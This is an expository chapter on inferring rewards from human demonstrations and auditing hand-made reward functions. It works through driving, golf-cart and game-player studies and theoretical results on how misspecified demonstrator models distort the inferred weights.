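Human behaviour sometimes shows that a hand-made reward is factually wrong. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) studied a modified golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England. Its planner used a hand-made cost function with three main rules. The function treated ground as an obstacle if its height varied a lot within a small area, treated areas the laser scanners could not see as blocked, and widened every obstacle to allow for the cart's size.

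Over a year, 13 people drove the cart more than 120 kilometres, and the researchers extracted over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each from this driving. They trained three neural networks to turn the scanners' measurements into a map of costs. They tested whether each cost function could distinguish the paths people had driven, which were known to be passable, from artificial paths that ran into obstacles. They set the thresholds so that no colliding path counted as passable.

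| Cost function | Prediction error (negative log-likelihood) | Driven paths wrongly classed as blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.1 | 44% |
| Standard network | 69.4 | 47% |
| Pooling network | 69.7 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 65.4 | 21% |

The hand-made function classed 44% of the driven paths as blocked. This is stronger evidence of a fault than a poor imitation score, because the cart had driven along those paths without hitting anything. But the rules were deliberately conservative, and their designers may have accepted some needless detours for safety.

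The table also shows that an imitation score can be misleading. All three networks predicted human driving better than the hand-made function did, but the standard network was slightly worse at recognising open paths, and the pooling network recognised none. People mostly drove down the middle of the path, so the networks had little chance to learn about its edges. Wulfmeier and colleagues noticed that all the learned costs were blurred around obstacles for this reason, and suggested adding examples of collisions to the training data.

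In another test, one of the scanners was tilted by one degree, which shifts its height readings by about 17 centimetres at a distance of ten metres. Flat ground then looks uneven where the two scanners' readings overlap, and the hand-made function classifies it as an obstacle. With the scanner tilted, that function classed 97% of the driven paths as blocked, compared with 53% for the multi-scale network.

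The network had an advantage because it could learn that people drive over ground that looks like this in the miscalibrated data, while the hand-made function kept its old rules. An engineer who noticed the tilt could recalibrate the scanner. As in Nottingham, the fault was in a measurement. Changing the weight on rough ground to compensate would have made the function less safe once somebody repaired the scanner.

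### How one more feature changed the other weights

Sun and colleagues tested whether the usual features were enough, whereas the previous cases compare learned rewards with hand-made ones. They took 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from the NGSIM recordings, using 100 to fit the weights and 53 for testing. They fitted the weights once with the usual features and once with an added courtesy term, which measures the extra cost a car imposes on another driver. All weights are penalties, and the table gives them relative to the weight on distance from the target lane.

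| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Courtesy | not included | 98,900 |

Adding courtesy to the reward divided the learned speed weight by about 100 and multiplied the jerk weight by about 100, so the ratio of speed weight to jerk weight fell from 36 to 0.003. If a planner's hand-set ratio were 1, the fit without courtesy would suggest that this ratio was too low, and the fit with courtesy would suggest that it was far too high.

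This is the problem of omitted features on real data, and the changes are large enough to raise doubts about both fits. Sun and colleagues report no uncertainty for the weights. A hundred similar manoeuvres may contain too little information to separate speed, jerk and courtesy, in which case the weights could change a lot with little effect on the predicted trajectories. The second fit's better predictions support including courtesy but don't establish that 98,900 is the right weight.

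Sun and colleagues also state that a reward that models human drivers better may not be the one a car should optimise. If the car's designers deliberately set the courtesy weight above the value fitted to human driving, an audit that used human driving as the standard would wrongly flag the higher weight.

### Players who want more than to win

The obvious reward for a game-playing program is progress or victory, but people play for other reasons too. In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) looked for those reasons in three years of records from *World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game. The records covered more than 70,000 players and gave their locations every ten minutes.

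Wang and colleagues defined five motives and measured each from the records. For each motive, they estimated how much each move was worth to a player who cared only about that motive. They then used a linear programme, as Ng and Russell had done, to find the weights that made the recorded moves as close to optimal as possible.

| Motive | How they measured it | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | speed of gaining levels | 0.40 |
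| Relationship | time in the current guild, a lasting group of players | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | recent visits to areas suited to team play | 0.16 |
| Escapism | length of sessions and days played in a row | 0.12 |
| Competition | visits to areas where players fight each other | 0.10 |

The fitted reward correctly predicted the next area a player would visit 56.5% of the time. A reward for advancement alone did so 45.9% of the time, so it describes these players noticeably worse. Adding small random errors to the fitted weights lowered accuracy to 52.5%, which suggests the records contain information about the weights.

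The weights depend on the units of measurement, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they interpret them as shares of motivation, with advancement making up 40%. Counting every visit to a competitive area as two would roughly halve the weight on competition without changing anyone's motives. The method also requires every weight to be zero or more, so it can't detect that some players dislike competing.

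The fitted weights also don't separate what players want from what they know how to do, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Some people spend hundreds of hours on solo quests and gain levels slowly. They may enjoy the quests or may not know a faster way to advance. If they don't know, a designer who treated the fitted weights as their preferences would give them more of the solo quests that were slowing their progress.

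The weight on advancement rose sharply around November 2008, when an update raised the maximum level from 70 to 80. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to players rushing to complete the new levels and to start new characters. But before the update, players could not advance characters already at level 70, so their behaviour could reveal little about how much they wanted to. The rise may therefore reflect the new opportunity to advance more than a stronger desire to do so.

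### Recent work on simulator defaults

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare weights inferred from human behaviour with a simulator's default weights, term by term. The closest example is Muslimani and colleagues' study of Gran Turismo 7, which used preferences between recorded drives instead of demonstrations. One of their two fitting methods gave a progress weight above the default and the other gave one below it, so the results don't show whether the default is too low.

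Their work shows how hard it is to set such weights by hand. In the lunar landing task, the eight default weights differ greatly in size, so giving every feature the same weight works badly. Practitioners who tuned the weights without the trajectory alignment coefficient tried an average of 50 changes each, and those who had it tried 44. All of them held advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work.

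Large differences in weights can also be harmless. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated arms on tasks such as pointing at and tracking targets. When the reward had no term for physical effort, changing the weight on distance to the target across three orders of magnitude hardly changed the behaviour. When it had an effort term, the relative size of the effort and distance weights mattered, and too large an effort weight made the arm fail the task. An analyst who found a hundredfold gap in the distance weight would therefore need to know which other terms were in the reward before calling the gap a fault.

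In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote the reward functions. By adjusting the weights, the researchers could make nearly all of these rewards, including those that had trained poor drivers, correlate almost perfectly with one that had trained a good driver. Agents trained on the adjusted rewards could still perform worse. A reward can therefore match a good one on recorded trajectories and still be worse for training. Gleave and colleagues had found the same with the reward they designed to mislead distance measures.

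Other recent systems combine learned and hand-set terms, which makes their rewards harder to compare with a hand-designed one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) learned rewards from people driving on a simulated highway with 35 other cars. For training, the researchers added a penalty of 50 for a collision. If the resulting reward were compared with a simulator's, a difference in the collision term would reflect the researchers' choice, not the drivers' behaviour.

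*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) fits weights to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people in small electric vehicles, who were asked to drive side by side and hold a conversation. The planner combines these weights with a separate safety layer that the weights cannot override, so they do not have to account for all collision avoidance.

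In simulation, the planner kept the two vehicles in a formation suited to conversation far more often than the human drivers had. In a clear aisle, it did so 81% of the time anticlockwise and 92% clockwise, compared with 53% and 56% for the drivers. Among obstacles, the figures were 61% and 69%, compared with 34% and 36%. This may be partly because the planner always looks for the best available pair of trajectories, while the fitting method assumes that people often choose worse ones. The planner also stayed in one formation, whereas the drivers alternated between two. These differences are a sizeable error if the goal is imitation, but passengers who want to talk might prefer the planner's driving to their own.

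## Telling a wrong reward from a wrong model of the demonstrator

The simulator's reward sets the penalty for one hard braking equal to the reward for half a unit of speed gain, while the weights fitted to the hundred drivers put the penalty at two units. Chance almost never produces a gap that large. The written reward may be wrong, but the same 20, 60 and 20 choices could also arise if the drivers are pursuing a goal that the designers don't share, acting on a false belief, making systematic errors, still learning to drive on this road, overlooking one of the manoeuvres, or responding to an omitted feature, as in the tailgating example.

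### False beliefs

The fit has so far assumed that drivers know overtaking brings one hard braking. Suppose they all expect two. They choose according to what they expect, so comparing following and then overtaking with the slow lane gives

θ₁ = ln(60/20) = 1.10

2θ₁ + 2θ₂ = ln(20/20) = 0, so θ₂ = −1.10

The trade-off rate falls from two to one, although the drivers' manoeuvres haven't changed. If the drivers expect b hard brakings, the rate is 2/b. At b = 4 it is 0.5, which is the simulator's rate, so a large enough false belief would explain the whole gap, and the written reward would match the drivers' own.

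The analyst can't tell from the existing recordings which value of b is right, because the model fits them perfectly for every value. To find out, the analyst can show the drivers how often overtaking really leads to hard braking and then record them again. If they already knew, 20% will still overtake. If they had expected two hard brakings, overtaking will now look as good as following, and 43% will overtake. If they had expected four, 57% will overtake. An easier test is to ask drivers what they expect and fit the weights to the expected counts. These weights are the ones to compare with the simulator's, because they measure how much drivers mind a hard braking that actually happens.

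In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier than they did, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that allows only random errors can't distinguish these explanations, but people can because they know that students usually underestimate the work.

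### Other goals and systematic errors

Suppose instead that the drivers' insurer charges them each time they brake hard. Without the charge, their weight on hard braking would be −1.10, and the charge adds another −1.10. The fitted −2.20 is then a correct estimate of what the drivers are pursuing, but half of it comes from the insurer's charge. Telling these drivers the facts about overtaking would change nothing, but suspending the charge for a month would raise overtaking to 43%.

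Systematic errors can push the weights either way. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but some of them take the $100 when the choice is between today and tomorrow. If drivers similarly give a hard braking only half its weight because it comes a few seconds after the speed gain, then

2θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ = 0, so θ₂ = −4.39

and the rate is 4. In this case the gap between the drivers and the simulator is larger than it looks. The analyst can test for this by varying the delay. If the braking came at once, these drivers would overtake only 3% of the time, while drivers who give a delayed braking its full weight would still overtake 20% of the time.

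Shah and colleagues simulated several such errors on a grid. An overconfident agent, which overestimates the probability of the most likely outcome, took the shortest path past a dangerous area. An underconfident one made a long detour. A fit that assumed both agents had correct beliefs would assign the first almost no penalty for danger and the second far too large a penalty. Another agent predicted that it would be tempted to stop at a small reward on the way to a large one, so it took a longer and more dangerous path around the small reward. A standard fit could easily assign the small reward a negative value.

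Such behaviour is not always clearly an error. A driver who gives later braking half its weight may care less about the future. Varying the delay shows that the driver weighs immediate and later braking differently, but someone still has to decide which weighting reflects what the driver really wants.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward R and a planner p. The planner is the rule that turns a reward into a policy, and it includes all the person's mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) is the observed policy π.

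Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's policy π and the environment perfectly. Even then, every reward R fits the behaviour, because we can choose a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this ambiguity doesn't necessarily shrink when the analyst watches the demonstrator in more environments. Choosing the wrong reward could also lead to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that, whatever policy a program adopts, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

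The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and describe three absurd pairs that do very well on this measure. Applied to a driver who always follows, they are:

- The driver wants nothing and follows regardless.
- The driver gets a reward of 1 for following and 0 for anything else, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
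- The driver gets −1 for following and 0 for anything else, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Running the planner on the reward produces the policy and takes very little code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd pairs need only the policy and a few more lines, so they are among the simplest that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of someone's wants and biases is more complex, in which case a preference for simplicity counts against it.

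Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite, because negating both the planner and the reward hardly lengthens the program. For the hundred drivers, the reversed explanation also predicts 20, 60 and 20. Its weights are −1.10 on speed gain and 2.20 on hard braking, and its drivers favour low rewards exactly as strongly as Boltzmann drivers favour high ones.

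The simplicity results are only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, a term that nobody has managed to define. The point about opposites is harder to avoid by changing the language, since almost any ordinary language has a short way to write a minus sign.

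They conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests they already share such assumptions. An audit can therefore go ahead, but it should state its assumptions so that a reader can dispute them. The explanations that matter are the plausible ones, such as that drivers expect one, two or four hard brakings. The audit can set aside the explanation that drivers enjoy hard braking and always try to avoid what they enjoy, because nobody will seriously propose it.

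### Assuming a bias, learning it, or finding other evidence

One reply is to build a known bias into the demonstrator model, as researchers have done for short-sightedness, attitudes to risk and false beliefs about how the environment works. But they may choose the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues point out that a method that attributed the late student's behaviour to an excessive preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A program acting on that reward might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

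Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, which still allows a reversed reward. To rule that out, they added one of two further assumptions: that the demonstrator is close to optimal, or that the analyst knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks. With known rewards, the method has two steps:

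1. Train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's policy from the environment and the known reward.
2. Freeze the network, and search for the rewards in the other tasks that make it reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy worsened the rewards far more than learning the bias improved them. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that, for the foreseeable future, programs will need a mixture of data and known facts about human biases. Better networks would reduce the planning errors, but the method would still need one of the two extra assumptions.

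An auditor can use known rewards without the network. Suppose the auditor pays drivers in a simulator, deducting as much for one hard braking as they earn for one unit of speed gain. Drivers who plan correctly will overtake and follow equally often. If they overtake only as often as they take the slow lane, the fit returns a rate of 2 when the true rate is 1, so their planning errors double the apparent penalty for braking. The auditor can correct for this by halving the rate fitted to the road recordings, which gives 1. This correction assumes that the drivers care only about the pay during the test and make the same mistakes on the road. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

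A known bias can make rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the analyst learns nothing about them from its choice. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the analyst can tell which one is larger, but only if they know that the person is optimistic.

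Other evidence, such as interviews and stated expectations, also helps only under assumptions about the person. Answering a question is a kind of behaviour too, and the analyst has to assume that people answer honestly and know what they want and expect. That assumption is often more believable than exact optimality or Boltzmann choice, and easier to check against other answers.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

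No demonstrator model is exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for unlimited data. They ask whether the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one when behaviour comes from one model but the analyst assumes another. Equivalent can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

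| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | none | none, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann choice | any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | some, but with no simple description | only a wrong weight on entropy |

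The false-belief example shows the difference between the two standards. If drivers expect 1.5 hard brakings, their true rate is 1.33. Following is then both the best and the most common manoeuvre, so the Boltzmann fit correctly identifies it as best, although the fitted rate of 2 is wrong. If they expect four, overtaking is the best manoeuvre by their own reward, but most of them still follow, so the fit gets both the rate and the best manoeuvre wrong. Behaviour alone can't show whether the condition holds, because the condition concerns what would actually be best for the drivers.

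Maximum causal entropy demonstrators don't always meet the condition for Boltzmann choice, because they can favour an inferior action that keeps more options open. Suppose one action leads to a single continuation worth 1, and another leads to ten continuations worth 0 each. With the standard weight on entropy, the demonstrator chooses the second action with probability 10/(10 + e), or about 79%. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann choice would conclude that the second action is better.

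Skalse and Abate also show that none of the three models is robust to wrong assumptions about the discount factor or how actions lead to next states, even by the weaker standard. Restricting rewards to weighted sums of features leaves the tolerated errors largely the same, though it can remove some cases where the inference fails.

### When small errors become large

Classifying two rewards only as equivalent or not equivalent treats a tiny error the same as a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the error with a STARC distance, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the two rewards are roughly unrelated. Their results are discouraging even with this graded measure.

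Small errors in the observed policy are harmless only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different policies. Skalse and Abate prove that this condition fails for every demonstrator model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy. For example, drivers with very weak preferences, with weights of 0.011 and −0.022, choose the three manoeuvres 33.2%, 33.6% and 33.2% of the time. Reversing the signs of both weights gives 33.5%, 33.1% and 33.5%, so opposite rewards change the choice frequencies by at most about half a percentage point.

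The hundred drivers are far from this case, since moving one driver from following to overtaking changes the rate only from 2.00 to 1.95. The theorem proves that the worst case is very bad, but not how often an analyst will encounter it.

The second result concerns the discount factor. If the assumed value γ₁ differs at all from the true value γ₂, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach at least 0.5, however close the two values are. Potential shaping is the reason. An analyst who assumes γ₁ regards r and r + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as interchangeable. But for someone who discounts at γ₂, the second reward equals

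r + [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The term in square brackets is harmless shaping, but the last term is a real bonus for reaching states with high potential. If the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98 and a state's potential is 1,000, the bonus is 10, which could outweigh everything else in the reward. Estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01 between studies.

Errors in the dynamics (the probabilities of different next states) have a similar effect. Suppose a reward includes 1,000 for one outcome of an action and −1,000 for the only other outcome. If the two are equally likely, they add nothing to the action's expected reward. If the first has a probability of 51%, they add 20.

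These examples require rewards with huge terms that cancel, which a short list of fixed features usually rules out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results if the true reward meets the restriction. With only speed gain and hard braking as features, the errors are moderate. If the braking comes five seconds after the speed gain, an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will report a rate of 2.1, but if the drivers' factor is really 0.95, their rate is 2.6. The false belief about overtaking is also an error in the dynamics, and it changed the rate in proportion to the belief. An audit should therefore repeat the fit over a plausible range of discount factors and outcome probabilities. It need not do so for β, because a wrong β changes only the scale of the weights.

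### Options the demonstrator did not consider

Every fit compares what people did with what they could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts after noticing its flashy packaging. The shopper didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

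The same thing can happen with the hundred drivers. Suppose 40 of them never notice that the overtaking lane is free, and 30 of these follow while 10 take the slow lane. Of the other 60, 20 overtake, 30 follow and 10 take the slow lane. The totals are still 20, 60 and 20, but only the second group considered overtaking. Their choices give θ₂ = ln 2 − 2 ln 3 = −1.50 and a rate of 1.4 instead of 2. If the analyst points out the free lane to everyone, overtaking should rise to 33%.

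Freedman and colleagues tested the effect in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, and a robot inferred the weights while assuming another set. They then compared the robot's behaviour with what it would have done if it had assumed the right set. Negative regret in the table means the wrong set happened to help. Each row covers 24 runs.

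| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some missing | yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Some extra | yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Some missing and some extra | yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Some extra | no | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Some missing and some extra | no | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. The last row stands out for its worst result, 24.7. In that row's cases, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. One simulated person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. All the alternatives the robot considered were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long route through lava.

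Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic error. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests a finishing point, but the robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Including that extra route caused a regret of 0.67.

They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the disastrous case less likely. The small benefit in the second row is much too uncertain to support this advice. The mean in the last row depends on a few extreme runs, but the explanation for those runs is convincing. The inattentive drivers show why an audit needs more caution. They belong in the second row, since the analyst assumes an extra option and following is the best manoeuvre either way. An agent trained on the fitted weights would correctly follow, so its regret would be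 zero, but the trade-off rate would still be wrong by almost half.

### Demonstrators who are learning or unskilled

People may also still be learning what is best for them. Suppose half the hundred drivers are new to the road. Of the 50 experienced drivers, 18 overtake, 24 follow and 8 take the slow lane, for a rate of 1.3. Of the 50 newcomers, 2 overtake, 36 follow and 12 take the slow lane, for a rate of 3.6. The combined counts are 20, 60 and 20, for a rate of 2, which describes neither group. The groups might differ for other reasons, such as age, so the best test is to track the same newcomers until their choices settle.

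*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can infer from such people while they learn. The only guarantee about its first kind of learner is that the average reward it loses per choice eventually shrinks to zero. An observer can find out what this learner likes best, but in general nothing more. The proof uses a learner who always takes the same action, and who would behave the same way whether that action was worth 1 and the others nothing, or all the actions were equally good.

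The second kind of learner makes Boltzmann choices using its own estimates of the rewards, which approach the true ones over time. The observer treats the share of times the learner has taken each action so far as if it were a Boltzmann probability. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error also shrinks to zero, and 100 times as many choices reduce it to roughly a tenth. The bound is much weaker when some actions are rare. The result assumes that the learner's estimates approach the true rewards, so it doesn't cover drivers who never discover how little braking overtaking involves.

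When the demonstrators never become skilled, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the rule of choice with a limit on how badly each person does. The analyst states that demonstrator k loses at most εₖ compared with the best policy. Every reward that satisfies

best possible value − value of demonstrator k's policy ≤ εₖ

for all the demonstrators remains feasible. Adding people can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues prove that it can shrink to rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even if nobody comes close to that policy, provided that the demonstrators' strengths cover enough of the task.

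The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy, the loss barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method rewards whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

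The method depends on the stated limits, which analysts rarely know. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance. In an audit, the verdict would then depend on the analyst's choice of limits. If we treat the hundred drivers as one demonstrator and express losses as a share of the gap between the best and worst manoeuvres, their loss is 40% under both the simulator's reward and the fitted weights. A limit of 40% therefore admits both rewards, while a limit of 30% rejects both and admits only rates from 0.8 to 1.5 and rates of 3 or more.

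### Choosing the tests

Existing recordings can provide the first clues if they show how long each driver has used the road, who pays for hard braking and what each driver could see. New recordings provide better evidence because the analyst can change one thing at a time for the same drivers.

Changing only one thing can still mislead if two explanations are true at once. Suppose drivers expect two hard brakings but give each half its weight because it comes later. The two errors cancel, and the fitted weight of −2.20 is correct. If the analyst corrects only the drivers' belief, overtaking rises to 43%, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the true rate is 1. Varying the delay as well would reveal the second error.

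| Explanation | What it does to the fitted weights | Sign in the recordings | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written reward is wrong | leaves them correct, so the gap is real | the rate is much the same for all groups of drivers and on all roads | the gap survives the tests below, and the designers confirm that they want what the drivers want |
| Drivers pursue another goal | adds the other goal to the weights | the rate varies with pay, insurance or instructions | remove the incentive and record the same drivers again |
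| Drivers hold a false belief | multiplies a weight by the expected amount divided by the real amount | stated expectations differ from measured outcomes | show drivers the real outcomes and see whether they change manoeuvre |
| Drivers err systematically | shrinks the weights on delayed costs, or distorts those on risks | the rate varies with delay or risk | vary the delay or risk, or use a paid task with a known reward |
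| Drivers are still learning | mixes early choices with settled ones | the rate drifts with experience | follow the same drivers until their choices settle |
| Drivers overlook an option | makes the option look less attractive than it is | drivers choose the option more often where it is easy to see | point out the option, or track where drivers look |

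## Finding and correcting the fault in the environment reward

Suppose the tests have ruled out the rival explanations. The hundred drivers know how much hard braking overtaking involves, nobody pays them to avoid it, and the designers confirm that they want cars to drive as these people do. In the simulator's reward, one hard braking offsets half a unit of speed gain, while for the drivers it offsets 2 units, so the reward is at fault. But several faults can produce the same gap, and each needs its own repair. Raising the braking penalty is right if the penalty is too low. If a feature is missing or a sensor is faulty, a higher penalty may improve driving on the recorded roads and make it worse elsewhere.

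### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Pattern in the weights | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trade-off rate | hard braking costs too little | the written features predict behaviour well, and the fitted rate differs from the written one by about the same factor on every road | change the weight |
| Missing feature | no term for following distance | the fitted weights change from road to road, and stop changing when the analyst adds the feature | add the feature |
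| Reward for means | penalty for changing lanes | the fitted weight is close to the written one in ordinary traffic, but shrinks or changes sign where the behaviour no longer helps | reward the outcome |
| Double counting | separate penalties for hard braking and jerk | each weight looks reasonable, but together they exceed the fitted total | remove the overlap |
| Bad input data | a map that marks an open road as private | large differences appear at a few places, or with one sensor | correct the data |

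These patterns are only clues. In the tailgating example, the fitted speed weight was 0.4 on the empty road and 0.1 on the busy one. A missing feature usually causes this kind of difference, but drivers who behave differently on the two roads for some other reason would also cause it.

A reward for means gives the agent credit for behaviour that usually leads to a good outcome, rather than for the outcome itself. The hard-braking penalty may be an example. Its purpose is presumably comfort and safety, but braking hard is the safe choice when a child runs into the road. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) points out that such penalties can conflict with safety. If the fitted reward has no term for collision risk, the weight on hard braking would change sign in recordings of emergencies. Ordinary recordings contain so few emergencies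 that the analyst may never see this change.

Double counting is easy to overlook. Suppose a reward subtracts 2 for each hard braking, which matches the drivers' weight, but also penalises jerk, and the jerk from each hard braking subtracts another 2. The total penalty is then 4, twice the drivers'. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, so that damage to the car counts twice. Deleting the collision penalty would leave out harm to people, and deleting the repair costs would leave out ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, and dropping only the penalty for damage to the car.

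A fitted weight near zero is not enough reason to delete a written term, because the demonstrators may have had too much else to attend to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who is teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup and keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The paper's program compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where an agent either optimises the feature or ignores it. It then displays the doubtful features and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. These targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than random ones. If a feature still varies as much in the new demonstrations, the person probably doesn't care about it.

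### Auditing the reward without demonstrations

Some faults can be found by inspecting the reward itself. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks and applied them to the driving rewards in 19 publications. They examined ten of the publications in detail. Only one of the ten described its task completely, so they relied mostly on writing to the researchers.

Four of the checks can establish a fault. They test whether the reward gives credit for means without a guarantee such as potential shaping, whether it ranks two drives in the opposite order from nearly everyone, whether it allows more risk than people accept, and whether trained agents have found a loophole in it. The other four are warning signs: missing attributes, double counting, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

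Thirteen of the 19 reward functions rewarded means to an end, such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking or steering straight. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Potential shaping would have avoided the problem. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the 13 and found that none separated the true reward from the added guidance. The developers of a racing agent acknowledged that their car didn't take the best line, partly because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

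To check how the rewards rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten detailed rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crashing drive a higher score.

The check must use the reward the agent receives. Suppose a car in highway-env could park in the rightmost lane for all 40 seconds. Under the listed weights, it would earn 0.1 × 40 = 4. Driving at 25 m/s in the same lane and crashing at the twentieth second would earn 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5, so crashing scores higher. After the default rescaling, parking earns 29.3 and crashing earns 16.7.

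### How much crashing a reward accepts

Preferring a parked car to a certain crash is a low standard. A stricter check asks how risky driving has to be before the reward favours staying parked. Let p be the probability of completing the trip at which the two options are equally good:

value of parking = p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of a crash

Take a reward of 100 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. Then

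0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p = 1/3

At this indifference point, the car crashes twice for every trip it completes. The completed trip covers 10 km and the two failed ones cover 5 km each, so the car crashes twice in 20 km, or once every 10 km. Any car that crashes less often than that earns more reward by driving than by parking. To require at least 100,000 km per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 50 to about a million.

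In highway-env, the steady driver covers 1 km and earns 34.7 after rescaling. With the values for parking and crashing given above, p is 0.70, and one crash every 2.9 km is acceptable under the reward. The rescaled reward therefore passes the ranking check but fails this one.

Knox and colleagues found that none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as that driver. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and the crash rate for the drunk teenager is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. But even an error of a factor of 100 would not change the result.

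Knox and colleagues argue that training can start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. This is their answer to designers who might object that a huge penalty teaches an unskilled agent not to move at all.

This check complements the fit, which can give only a lower limit on the collision penalty when the drivers never crash. People can say what crash rate they would accept, and the formula converts that rate into a weight.

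### Tuning by trial and error

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or features, and repeated this until the driving was satisfactory.

Designers work this way partly because the true measure of success is often hard to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this measure may be 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so designers substitute a reward that gives feedback more often. In a controlled study, they observed expert practitioners designing rewards and found signs of overfitting, meaning that a reward suits the conditions it was designed under better than others. Knox and colleagues had already raised this concern, because the weights may depend on the learning algorithm and on how long each trial agent trained, and designers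 usually train the final agent for longer.

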